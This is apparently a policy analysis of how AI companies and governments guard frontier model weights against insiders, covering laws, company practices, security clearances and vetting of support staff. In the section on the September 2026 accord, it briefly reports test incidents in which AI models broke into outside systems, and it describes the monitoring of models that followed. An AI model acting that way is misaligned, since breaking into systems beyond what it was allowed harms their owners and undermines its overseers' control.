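The EU has the most detailed rules on insiders. Its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to protect both the model and its physical infrastructure. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, but Meta refused and has to show in another way that it meets the Act.

Companies that sign must say which attackers their security is meant to stop, including insiders. They must run background checks on employees and contractors who have access to unreleased weights or could reasonably get it, and on people with access to the systems that control who can reach the weights. Only people who need to be there may enter data centres and other sensitive workplaces, and companies must regularly inspect these places for unauthorised people and devices. Staff also get training in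 recognising and reporting insider threats.

The phrase about people who could reasonably get access covers the support staff who pose the greatest risk of theft. It probably includes a technician who can remove a drive and a help desk agent who can reset a weight custodian's login, but not a lobby receptionist. The entry limits and inspections apply regardless of job. Together, these rules come close to checking people in proportion to their access.

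A company can replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same aim. For example, it might escort a technician it can't lawfully investigate. That could be useful in EU countries such as Germany, because the Code doesn't itself authorise private employers to process criminal records.

*Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, shows how a company could turn the Code into a policy. It includes encryption of weights, limits on unmonitored internal access to them and measures against insider threats. Its security rules apply only to models at least as capable as one whose weights anyone can already download. For a model that could carry out damaging cyberattacks cheaply, it sets RAND's SL3 as the security goal before the company develops the model. That would cover insiders earlier than Google's framework does. METR offers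 the document as an illustration and says it doesn't consider it state of the art.

The Code also requires companies to report serious security breaches, including theft of weights, to the EU's AI Office within five days. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies send their full frameworks to the AI Office but need to publish only summaries, and only where publication helps to reduce risk. Outsiders therefore can't see from the public version which contractors a company has checked.

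### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company secures unreleased weights against modification or transfer by "internal or external parties". The law doesn't set a minimum level of security or mention background checks. A framework that covered only engineers would probably meet the requirement to describe these security measures.

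The law has more force once a company has made a promise. Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about whether they follow their own frameworks, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A company that claims to vet everyone who enters its data halls but exempts a cooling contractor would risk a penalty. A vague framework carries less risk, so the law may encourage companies to write less about support staff.

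SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, but only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. Guards, cleaners and technicians generally don't qualify, though they may notice a security lapse first. California's general whistleblower law protects them if they report what they reasonably believe is a violation of the law, but a lapse such as a broken camera usually isn't one.

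SB 53's reporting rule for thefts is also narrow. Unauthorised access to weights, or their theft, counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. If a bribed technician stole a company's best model and no one was hurt, the company would not have to report it to California under this law. The European code would require a report within five days.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature's original 2025 bill called for administrative and technical protections as well as physical ones, which would have directly covered doors and guards. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to California's law. Companies will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. A new office in New York's financial regulator will oversee the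 companies.

An older California rule covers contract security guards better than either act does. They must register with the state, which involves fingerprints and a criminal history check. The rule applies to contract guards in any industry, including any who work at OpenAI. California has no similar requirement for data centre technicians.

### The White House

Two federal documents from June 2026 come closer to the subject than the September ones. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) concerns AI in national security agencies. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), an executive order, directs agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to a powerful model up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. The conditions on that access include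 "insider-risk" requirements, which protect the model while the government has it but do not require a company to check its own contractors. The order also rules out using the framework to create a mandatory licence for new models.

The administration decided not to publish the resulting framework (Nolan 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*), and it was still unpublished in mid-October (Conner 2026, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*). Companies reportedly have to keep a submitted model in a high-security environment, log access to it in detail and limit their own employees' access during the review. This would be the strictest federal rule on who may come near a frontier model. Nobody outside the process can tell whether it also applies to the technicians who maintain the machines, or what happens to the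 limits after the 30 days.

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an order and announced an industry accord. The order replaces the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in government use (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026), but this change does not improve security.

The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, along with OpenAI's president, signed a voluntary White House AI safety accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Companies monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, an internal team checks that those controls work, an outside auditor checks again, and an independent board committee receives the reports. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) notes that the companies had already adopted several of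 these practices. Neither article mentions vetting, contractors or theft of weights. The accord appears to focus on insider risk from the models themselves, which is understandable after a series of incidents in which models broke into outside systems during tests.

*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described it as only "a start". The accord creates no legal duty, but an outside auditor who already has access to a company's records under it could also sample contractor badges and check whether each holder was vetted and whether the badge stopped working when the person left.

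The table sets out whom each text covers.

| Text | Insiders it covers | Contractors and support staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's ASL-3 standard, May 2025 | Employees, except those with lasting access to systems that process weights | Cleaners acting alone, yes; data centre technicians, probably not; anyone working for a state, no |
| Anthropic's third policy, February 2026 | As a goal, people whose development work leaves records | Few, unless Anthropic adds door records |
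| OpenAI's framework, April 2025 | People with accounts, according to their job | Those with accounts, such as help desk agents |
| Google DeepMind's framework, September 2025 | Insiders from SL3 upwards | Through RAND's measures for each level |
| Meta's framework, version 2 | "Internal" threat actors | Unclear |
| EU Code of Practice, July 2025 | People who have access to unreleased weights or could reasonably get it | Contractors named; limits on entry apply to everyone |
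| California's SB 53 | "Internal or external parties" | Left to each company |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Close to California's law | Left to each company |
| June 2026 executive order | People handling a model while the government has access | No duty on companies to check their own |
| September 2026 order and accord | None in the published accounts | None in the published accounts |

The draft SL5 Standard, which binds nobody, is more specific about cleaners than any of these.

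### What companies have done

Companies have done more to secure their buildings than their published policies suggest. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had tightened security after fears of foreign spying. Staff needed a fingerprint scan to enter some areas. Only approved people could work on certain projects, and in shared offices they could discuss the work only with each other. OpenAI also kept some technology on computers without an internet connection, blocked unapproved outgoing connections and strengthened physical security at data centres.

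A second Financial Times investigation, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026), followed in November 2026. According to the article, OpenAI now separates parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces", and keeps public and private meeting rooms in different areas with different access rules. Meta's Superintelligence Lab has a building in Menlo Park that other staff can't enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs that involve watching its own staff.

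Turnstiles make it harder to wander into a sensitive room, but cleaners still work behind them. It isn't public whether OpenAI and Meta vet or escort these cleaners. The measures also have gaps for employees, since OpenAI staff found a hidden recorder in an executive conference room more than a year after the 2025 report.

Companies are also hiring people to look for spies. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) gives figures that Reuters compiled from Revelio Labs, which tracks company workforces. By mid-November, Anthropic had hired 33 people for counterintelligence work in 2026, up from 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024. OpenAI had hired 22, up from nine, and Nvidia had hired 16. Most of these jobs pay between $200,000 and $500,000.

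The trend is clearer than the exact numbers. Revelio has to decide which jobs count as counterintelligence, and former intelligence officers don't always describe their work in detail online. The count wouldn't include outside firms that investigate staff for AI companies. It also covers hires rather than current employees, and some of those hired will have left.

At those salaries, Anthropic's 33 hires cost between $6.6 million and $16.5 million a year, at least twice as much as a $10,000 raise for 300 support workers. The raise would complement the hires, because a counterintelligence team needs support workers to report strange offers.

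Eric O'Neill, a former FBI counterintelligence operative whom Ma quotes, recommends training executives to recognise manipulation. Warning signs include an unusually fast-moving relationship, persistent questions about sensitive business, and encouragement to keep secrets. An executive assistant or a night-shift technician could face the same approach, with less money and flattery. The company now employs people who could teach these staff to recognise it, and an hour of paid training would cost little.

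In the filing for its stock market listing in November, Anthropic said it had been "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities" and expected this to continue. It also warned that state-backed actors and competitors could pressure staff after they join.

### What an outsider can check

Anyone can compare successive versions of the published policies, which is how critics noticed Anthropic's exception for sophisticated insiders within days. The signatories of the European code and the September accord are also public, as are the requirements in companies' job adverts. Hiring counts are harder to check because readers have to trust Revelio's method, but a rival data firm could repeat the count.

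The reports on offices are harder to check. A visitor to OpenAI could see a turnstile but not which badges open it. The Financial Times relied partly on unnamed people familiar with each company's plans. On the record, OpenAI said only that it takes the protection of its technology, data and people seriously, and Anthropic told the newspaper that it runs strict personnel vetting, access controls and insider-risk monitoring. Anthropic's statement could be true even if "personnel" excludes everyone employed by contractors.

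The evidence for AI companies' claims about how they protect model weights comes almost entirely from the companies themselves. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard called for independent testing and for audits of whether controls work, but the findings were to go to Anthropic's management. Companies have good reason to keep the details private, since publishing security flaws would mainly help thieves. Regulators can ask for more than the public sees, but neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act gives state inspectors a routine right to inspect data centres in person.

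Stock market rules put some pressure on companies to be open about security. Investors can sue a company over false statements in the filing it makes to list its shares, so Anthropic's warning about fake applicants carries more legal weight than a comment to a journalist. Under a 2023 Securities and Exchange Commission rule, listed companies must also report a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, and it would be hard to argue that the theft of a frontier model's weights doesn't. The public is therefore more likely to hear about a theft at Anthropic, Google or Meta than at a private company such as OpenAI, although the government can delay a disclosure that would endanger national security.

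Support staff can check some claims. A cleaner knows whether anyone ran a background check before the first shift, whether the contractor paid for the time the check took, and whether there is a number to call about a suspicious offer. Journalists and unions could learn more about contractor vetting by asking a few dozen workers at a site than by reading any published framework. Court records also help. The Clorox suit revealed a gap between a written help desk procedure and what agents allegedly did on the phone.

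Companies could make such claims easier to check without helping an attacker by publishing how many people may enter a data hall unescorted, how many of those work for contractors, what share of each group has passed a background check, and how long it usually takes to cancel a badge after someone leaves. An outside auditor could confirm the figures from a sample of records. Compiling them could also show a company problems with its contractor figures before anyone else saw them.

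## Government security clearances for AI company staff

A security clearance is a government decision that a person may see classified information. Before granting one, the US government searches files that private vetters can't, including those of the FBI and the CIA. Some people who fear espionage at AI companies therefore want the companies' staff to hold clearances, though they mostly have researchers in mind. Current rules make it hard to clear a researcher who does no work for the government, and harder still to clear an office cleaner.

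### How a clearance works

Firms that do classified work follow a federal rule, 32 CFR Part 117. Neither they nor their employees can simply apply for a clearance. The process runs roughly like this:

1. A government agency, or a contractor that already has approval, sponsors the company because it needs classified information for a contract or a bid. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*, a company can't sponsor itself.
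2. Officials examine the company. It must exist under US law, operate in the United States and have a record of honest dealing, and foreign owners must not have too much influence over it. Its senior manager, its security officer and the head of its insider threat programme need clearances of their own.
3. The company nominates the employees who need the information. Each one fills in the SF-86, the government's long questionnaire.
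4. Investigators, mostly from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), check records. For Top Secret they also interview the applicant and people who know them.
5. An adjudicator weighs the results against 13 guidelines, which cover debts, drug use and relatives abroad, among other things. An industry applicant who faces rejection gets written reasons and can ask for a hearing before an administrative judge.
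6. Continuous vetting follows. Computers check criminal, financial and other records for as long as the person holds the clearance, and alert officials to anything new. The government used to reinvestigate people every five or ten years instead.

Only US citizens can hold a full clearance. In rare cases the government lets a non-citizen with urgently needed skills see specific information, but never at Top Secret level. Clearance holders can see only the secrets at their level that they need for their work.

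The wait is long and has recently grown. ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026) gave 227 days for Top Secret and 156 for Secret in the first quarter of the 2026 fiscal year, leaving out the slowest tenth of cases. The recruitment site's later figures for new industry applicants are higher, as ClearanceJobs reported after officials met contractors:

| Stage | Top Secret, days | Secret, days |
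|---|---|---|
| Initiation | 20 | 21 |
| Investigation | 97 | 59 |
| Adjudication | 126 | 117 |
| Total | 243 | 197 |

Investigations have become much faster across the government. According to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026), DCSA cut its time for the group that includes Top Secret cases from 157 days to 60. But its unfinished cases grew from 98,000 in January 2026 to more than 152,000 by the third quarter of the fiscal year. Part of the increase came from continuous vetting, as alerts that needed an investigator tripled to 27,000 in one quarter.

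The council estimates, from incomplete data, that about 80% of the workers going through vetting can start before the final decision, on a preliminary one that officials make from the form, fingerprints and a few quick checks. A person who already holds a clearance can move between jobs within the Department of War in about two days, so a company with classified work could save months by hiring guards from another cleared site.

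Officials hope to speed up the rest of the process with AI. In *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (DiMolfetta, 2026), a DCSA official describes software that makes "little tiny decisions" and passes the result to a person. Industry applicants haven't seen much benefit yet, since adjudication alone still takes about four months. The timing figures may also be unreliable. GAO, Congress's auditor, found that some of the data officials used to oversee the process in 2024 were inaccurate or incomplete, and that nobody measured part of the initiation stage.

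### Why a cleaner at an AI company can't get one

Under a 2009 executive order, the government can generally classify only information that it owns or controls, or that someone produces for it. Weights that a company trains with its own money normally don't qualify. An engineer who can copy the company's best model may therefore handle no classified information that would require a clearance.

A few AI company employees can get clearances through government contracts. In mid-2025 the Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. An agency can sponsor a company for the classified parts of such work, and the company can then nominate the engineers who do it, but not the rest of its staff. Part 117 requires contractors to request as few clearances as the work needs and forbids them to build up a reserve of cleared employees.

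Under a 1995 executive order, agencies may not grant a clearance just so that someone can enter or move around a controlled area, if they can reasonably keep classified information away from that person. An AI company with one classified room can lock up the papers and escort the cleaner. It could get the cleaner cleared only if the work exposed them to classified information despite these precautions.

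Intelligence agencies often have secrets on thousands of desks, so they hire cleaners who hold Top Secret clearances, sometimes with a polygraph test, and escort uncleared workers on one-off jobs. Some support jobs at private contractors also require a clearance. For example, federal regulations require the people who watch the alarms for a contractor's classified areas to hold a Secret clearance, and a US citizen with the same eligibility must supervise them at all times.

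At nuclear sites, by contrast, the Energy Department's rule covers access to "special nuclear material", meaning plutonium and enriched uranium, as well as classified matter. A cleaner who works unescorted near weapons material therefore needs government approval even if there are no documents in the room. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a similar requirement for staff, including guards, at the few private factories that process weapons-grade uranium. Ordinary nuclear power plants rely on their own checks.

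The nuclear rules require a government check for access to something dangerous, whether or not it is secret. Congress could do the same for model weights, which would let a data centre technician qualify for a check without a classified contract, but it hasn't. Such a law would have to settle which models are dangerous enough to cover, how long a model stays covered after rivals catch up, and whether the technician has to be a citizen.

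### Who wants government-grade vetting

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known early case for clearances in *Situational Awareness*, a June 2024 essay series published two months after the company dismissed him. He expected AI to match human researchers by about 2027 and thought China would try to steal whatever made that possible. He called for clearances and intense vetting, constant monitoring of staff, and data centres with cleared personnel and protection like that of the most secure military bases. He thought only the government had the expertise to do this. Gladstone AI, a consultancy that had written a report on AI risks for the State Department, also urged government-grade security against foreign spies.

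Their argument has gained supporters in Washington. At a House Intelligence Committee hearing on 21 July 2026, H.R. McMaster, national security adviser in President Trump's first term, said that work against foreign spies had "lagged way behind". Frank Cilluffo, a former homeland security official, told the committee that Chinese intelligence would now be looking at frontier AI companies. Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026) notes that the White House has no dedicated framework to protect AI from espionage, although it has issued such orders for quantum technology.

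The Intelligence Authorization Act mandates an "AI security playbook" that covers model weights, insider threats and clearance decisions, according to ClearanceJobs. The playbook could help companies learn how to vet staff well, but it would not grant clearances.

The SL5 Task Force is working on a partnership with the government alongside its private Sensitivity Levels. The partnership would give companies access to government vetting through classified contracts or new laws. The private scheme is a fallback in case that takes years or never happens.

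President Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11) in June 2026. It gives the defence and energy secretaries, the director of national intelligence and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) 120 days to develop partnerships with "willing private-sector companies". These may include sharing threat intelligence, "assisting with personnel vetting" and improving the physical security of data centres. The work goes through the NSA's AI Security Center. Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government* places the center inside the part of the agency that already helps defence contractors with cybersecurity.

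The memorandum's term "assisting" is vague. The memorandum doesn't offer companies clearances or change the citizenship rule, and it doesn't mention contractors' staff. The 120-day period ended in early October. On 8 December the NSA said it was working with AI companies to defend against foreign intelligence services, which "are actively targeting their models, research, and people" (Lotz, 2026, *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*). The published statement doesn't mention vetting, so outsiders can't tell whether the government has yet vetted any AI company employees under NSPM-11.

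AI companies have brought in former national security officials. According to Constantin, an FBI veteran of nearly 24 years runs OpenAI's corporate security, and Anthropic's national security advisory council includes David Cohen, a former deputy director of the CIA. Former officials know what security threats to look for, but they lost access to the government's files when they left.

### Foreign employees

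The citizenship rule is the main reason AI companies are wary of clearances. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University estimated that roughly 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in July 2023 were foreign-born or had studied abroad. *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, a July 2026 article in Just Security, cites this figure and a study of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. About 38% of these researchers had taken their first degree in China, up from 29% five years earlier, and 72% of the China-educated researchers now work at US institutions. Some of these people have since become citizens and could hold a clearance, so the figures overstate how many a company would lose. The loss would still be very large, and China is the most likely destination for some of them.

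Before the June executive order on AI, some officials suggested going further than the clearance rules by barring foreign employees of US companies from frontier models altogether. Industry objected, and the order did not include the ban.

A few days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department imposed a similar restriction through export controls. It told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before any foreign person could use two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide and cut off its own foreign employees' access. The department lifted the controls on 30 June after two weeks of negotiation. They applied only to those two models, but the department could impose the same rule on another model.

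Supporters of exclusion doubt that vetting is sufficient. The Washington Times (2026) reported on a letter about the US national laboratories, which had approved as many as 3,200 Chinese nationals for access in recent years. The letter called the checks on them insufficient and warned that they could overwhelm the Energy Department's screeners. It also said that Beijing can compel researchers with no government ties to hand over what they learned. This risk is serious because no background check can predict what a person will do when the police visit their parents. US citizens can also have parents in China, so a rule based on citizenship would miss part of the problem.

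Just Security proposes a middle way that exporters have used for decades. Under US law, showing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the country counts as exporting it to that person's country. Defence and chip companies handle this with technology control plans, which set out who may see what and under which conditions. An AI company's plan would scale the checks to a person's access:

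- Most employees would only need a check of their immigration status and of government watch lists.
- People who query unreleased models, or test them for dangerous knowledge about weapons or hacking, would face questions about foreign travel, business ties and regular contact with foreign officials.
- The few who could move raw weights or switch off a model's safeguards would get the closest look, with a detailed questionnaire, continuous vetting and the government's own guidelines for adjudicating clearances.

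The company would also log prompts to internal models and the responses, since a model can produce controlled information that was never in any file. Some jobs would still need an export licence, which the company must request separately for each person. Chinese nationals would probably have to stay out of certain weapons-related tests.

Tiered screening based on access fits the evidence on who steals better than a ban on foreign staff does, and it leaves most foreign researchers in their jobs. Its weakness for support staff is that the bottom tier is broad. A night technician who queries no model and has no account on the cluster might be placed there, despite being able to take a drive out of a server. The company would have to treat physical access the same way as computer access. It would also need to check US citizens in sensitive posts as closely as foreign nationals, because many spies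 are citizens and discrimination laws already limit screening by origin.

Just Security's proposal also addresses a California law that requires employers who order an investigative report from an outside firm to tell the applicant and provide a copy on request. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that this can stop companies from checking for foreign influence, because they can't share a counterintelligence assessment with the person it concerns. The government would instead keep the sensitive information and send the company only a recommendation. Companies could then screen applicants without disclosing the assessment, but applicants would be worse off than people who apply for a clearance, who get reasons and a hearing. A recommendation scheme needs similar protection, such as a review by an official who can see the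 file and had no part in the original decision.

### A clearance rule for codebreaking research

Clearances for AI staff became a practical question in December 2026. The NSA is considering requiring clearances for people in the AI industry who do sensitive work on cryptography, the mathematics that protects banking and communications. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report, says the agency also wants a first look at important codebreaking results. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have already paused such research at the NSA's request. It isn't clear whether the proposals would become formal rules or who would enforce them.

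People normally get a clearance to receive the government's secrets, but under this arrangement researchers would need one to continue work that their own company started. Some non-American cryptographers could lose the right to read their own results if the government classified them. Companies would have to seek exemptions or keep the research for Americans.

*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that one fear among intelligence officials is that China could steal the companies' work and use it to break encryption. If theft is the concern, the rule would be a partial answer at best, because it would clear the mathematicians and leave out the technicians, administrators and help desk agents who run the systems that hold their results.

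OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supports the government's claim to decide how companies do AI encryption research and who sees the results. *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* (Geller, 2026) describes industry heavyweights and independent experts who disagree and think the controls would damage national security. The cybersecurity expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math". Foreign companies can make the same discoveries.

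Soghoian's objection is strong for cryptography but weaker for model weights. A mathematician in another country may find the same proof next month, but nobody can work out a model's weights that way. Delay matters in both cases. One of Reuters' sources said that the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, when some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind. A new employee's 243-day wait for a clearance would be more than two and a half times as long as that lead.

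### Leverage over companies and pressure on whistleblowers

Governments can revoke clearances as well as grant them. US courts rarely second-guess the reasons, because the Supreme Court ruled in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) that these decisions belong mainly to the executive branch. In April 2025 President Trump revoked the clearance of Chris Krebs, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency who had rejected claims that the 2020 election was stolen. The same order suspended the clearances of staff at SentinelOne, the security company where Krebs worked. SentinelOne said it could carry on because fewer than ten of its employees held clearances. An AI company that needed cleared staff to run its models would be unable to run them under a similar order.

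AI companies already depend on the government's goodwill. Early in 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to drop its limits on the use of its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. In NSPM-11 Trump told agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. One of those policies is that suppliers must not be able to switch off a system the military relies on. VandeHei calls the NSA's scrutiny of unreleased models something like "a secret regulatory regime", and reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. A clearance requirement would give the government more leverage, which officials could aim at a single executive or team.

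Defenders of clearances can reply that the government can put pressure on a company without them, as it did with the export letter in June. They can also point out that a law could set limits, such as written reasons, a deadline for decisions and an independent appeal. Both replies are fair, but a clearance scheme set up quickly through agreements with the NSA would probably have none of those limits at first.

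Clearances may also discourage whistleblowing. People who receive one sign a lifelong secrecy agreement, and those with access to intelligence secrets must submit much of what they write about their work for review before publication. An employee who thinks a new model is unsafe might need the government's permission to describe the problem, and might keep quiet to protect a clearance they also need for their next job. Since 2012, federal rules have forbidden officials from revoking a clearance to punish a whistleblower, and Congress has extended protection to contractors. Whistleblowers must still complain through official channels, which helps little if those channels are at fault.

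Fear of losing a clearance would discourage support staff from reporting faults more than it would researchers. A guard who loses a clearance after reporting a fault can't work at any cleared site in the region, while a researcher can usually find uncleared work at better pay. Debt is also among the most common reasons for refusing a clearance, and cleaners are more likely than engineers to have debts they can't pay. A company that required clearances for contract work would lose some loyal people because of debt alone.

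### Snowden and Teixeira

Edward Snowden and Jack Teixeira both held Top Secret clearances, and both did technical support work rather than intelligence analysis.

Snowden's first job connected with the NSA was in 2005, as a guard at a University of Maryland research centre that the agency sponsored. He later worked for the CIA and then for NSA contractors, and in 2013 he gave journalists a large number of secret files. A House committee estimated that he took about 1.5 million documents, and linked the start of the mass copying to a reprimand he had received two weeks earlier. Snowden and his supporters dispute much of the committee's report. He faces charges under the Espionage Act and lives in Russia. Courts later found that the bulk collection of Americans' phone records, one of the programmes he revealed, was unlawful.

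USIS, a private firm, reinvestigated Snowden for the government in 2011. According to press reports of an official review, its investigators hadn't properly followed up an earlier security problem or an unreported trip to India, and had learned little from anyone who knew him except his mother and girlfriend. The Justice Department later accused USIS of skipping the final quality review on hundreds of thousands of investigations. A better check might have raised questions, but it could hardly have found a plan to copy files, since by the committee's account he began copying them the following year.

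Teixeira was an IT worker in the Massachusetts Air National Guard who posted secret documents, many of them about the war in Ukraine, to an online chat group. He got his clearance in 2021, although his school had suspended him in 2018 over remarks about weapons and violence, and local police had refused him a gun permit. He pleaded guilty in 2024 and received a 15-year sentence.

The Air Force inspector general's report on the case describes lapses like those of a badly run data centre. At night Teixeira's unit had a crew of three who mainly kept the air conditioning running and answered the phones. They could spend hours alone, and nobody monitored what they printed. Colleagues saw him take notes on intelligence or look at material he had no reason to read, and managers told him to stop, but some of them didn't report him to security officials. His clearance investigation had raised questions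 that never reached his unit. The Air Force disciplined 15 people.

The effectiveness of security clearances is hard to measure. Roughly four million people are eligible for access to US secrets. Even if the system had stopped nine out of ten would-be leakers, the public would still have heard about Snowden and Teixeira and would know nothing about the others. Officials can't count the spies who were deterred by the questionnaire, and they don't follow rejected applicants to see who would have stolen something. Herbig's list of convicted and accused spies doesn't allow a fair comparison between cleared and uncleared people, because people without clearances seldom had secrets to take. AI companies give thousands of uncleared people access to very valuable information, so they may eventually provide a rough comparison, but only if they disclose thefts.

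The cases do show the limits of a clearance. Both men had access to far more than their jobs required and worked for long periods without anyone checking what they copied, and in both cases someone had already noticed a problem. A cleared technician with the same freedom at an AI company could do the same, and the company might watch the technician less closely after spending 243 days on the clearance.

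### Three ways to use the government's help

A company and the government could try to clear everyone on site, clear a few people and escort the rest, or have the company do the vetting with information from the government.

| Option | What it requires | Who it leaves out | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear everyone | A new law, or classified work across the whole site | Nearly all non-citizens | Long waits, and the loss of foreign researchers |
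| Clear a few, escort the rest | A sponsor and a classified contract | Nobody, but most people need an escort in the classified rooms | Many escort hours, and little effect outside those rooms |
| Share threat information with private vetters | A few cleared people at the company, and rules for refusals | Nobody, if contractors' staff count | Finds only people the government already knows about |

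High turnover would make it impractical to clear everyone. Suppose a campus has 300 contract guards, cleaners and technicians. If they left at the same rate as airport screeners before 2001, 126% a year, the average worker would stay about 290 days after waiting 243 days for a Top Secret clearance. Keeping all 300 posts filled would require about 250 people to be waiting for clearance at any time. With the 19% turnover that San Francisco's airport reached after it raised pay, that number would fall to about 38. Preliminary decisions would shorten the wait, but they rest on quick checks that a company can mostly buy itself.

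Clearing a few staff makes sense at companies that already do classified work, and the rules more or less require it. The cleared group could include the security chief, some of the people who control weights, and a few escorts. These clearances do not protect copies of the same weights that may sit on uncleared machines in the larger part of the company, where a state that wanted them would naturally look.

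Sharing information could cover the most staff. A company would send names, with the workers' consent, and the government would check them against its own files. American ports offer a large precedent. Since 2009, dock workers, lorry drivers and others who enter secure port areas without an escort have needed a federal card called a TWIC. The Transportation Security Administration checks each applicant's criminal record, immigration status and possible links to terrorism. The card costs about $125 for five years and is open to permanent residents, and rejected applicants can appeal or ask for a waiver. Britain has a comparable check for people who work unescorted at sites at risk of terrorist attack, whether or not they see secrets.

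Screening for an AI data centre card would also need to check for ties to foreign intelligence services, which is harder. The files cover people the government already suspects, so they would miss a technician who takes a first bribe after the check. A worker who shares a name with a suspect could also lose a job without learning why, which is the strongest reason to copy the appeals process along with the card.

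Information about methods may be more useful than the names of suspects. It could have helped Coinbase link its bribed support agents to one another sooner. If the FBI knows that someone is offering cash to technicians at three data centres in Texas, a company can warn its own night shift without naming anyone. Such details are often classified, so someone at the company needs a clearance to receive them. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the Department of Homeland Security runs a classified programme to protect critical infrastructure. The programme lets officials clear people at companies that have no classified contract, and it looks like the easiest place to start.

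In 2011, undercover government auditors got into several ports with counterfeit cards, partly because guards only glanced at the photos. To avoid the same problem, a data centre would need readers that check each card electronically and guards with enough time to compare the photo with the holder's face.
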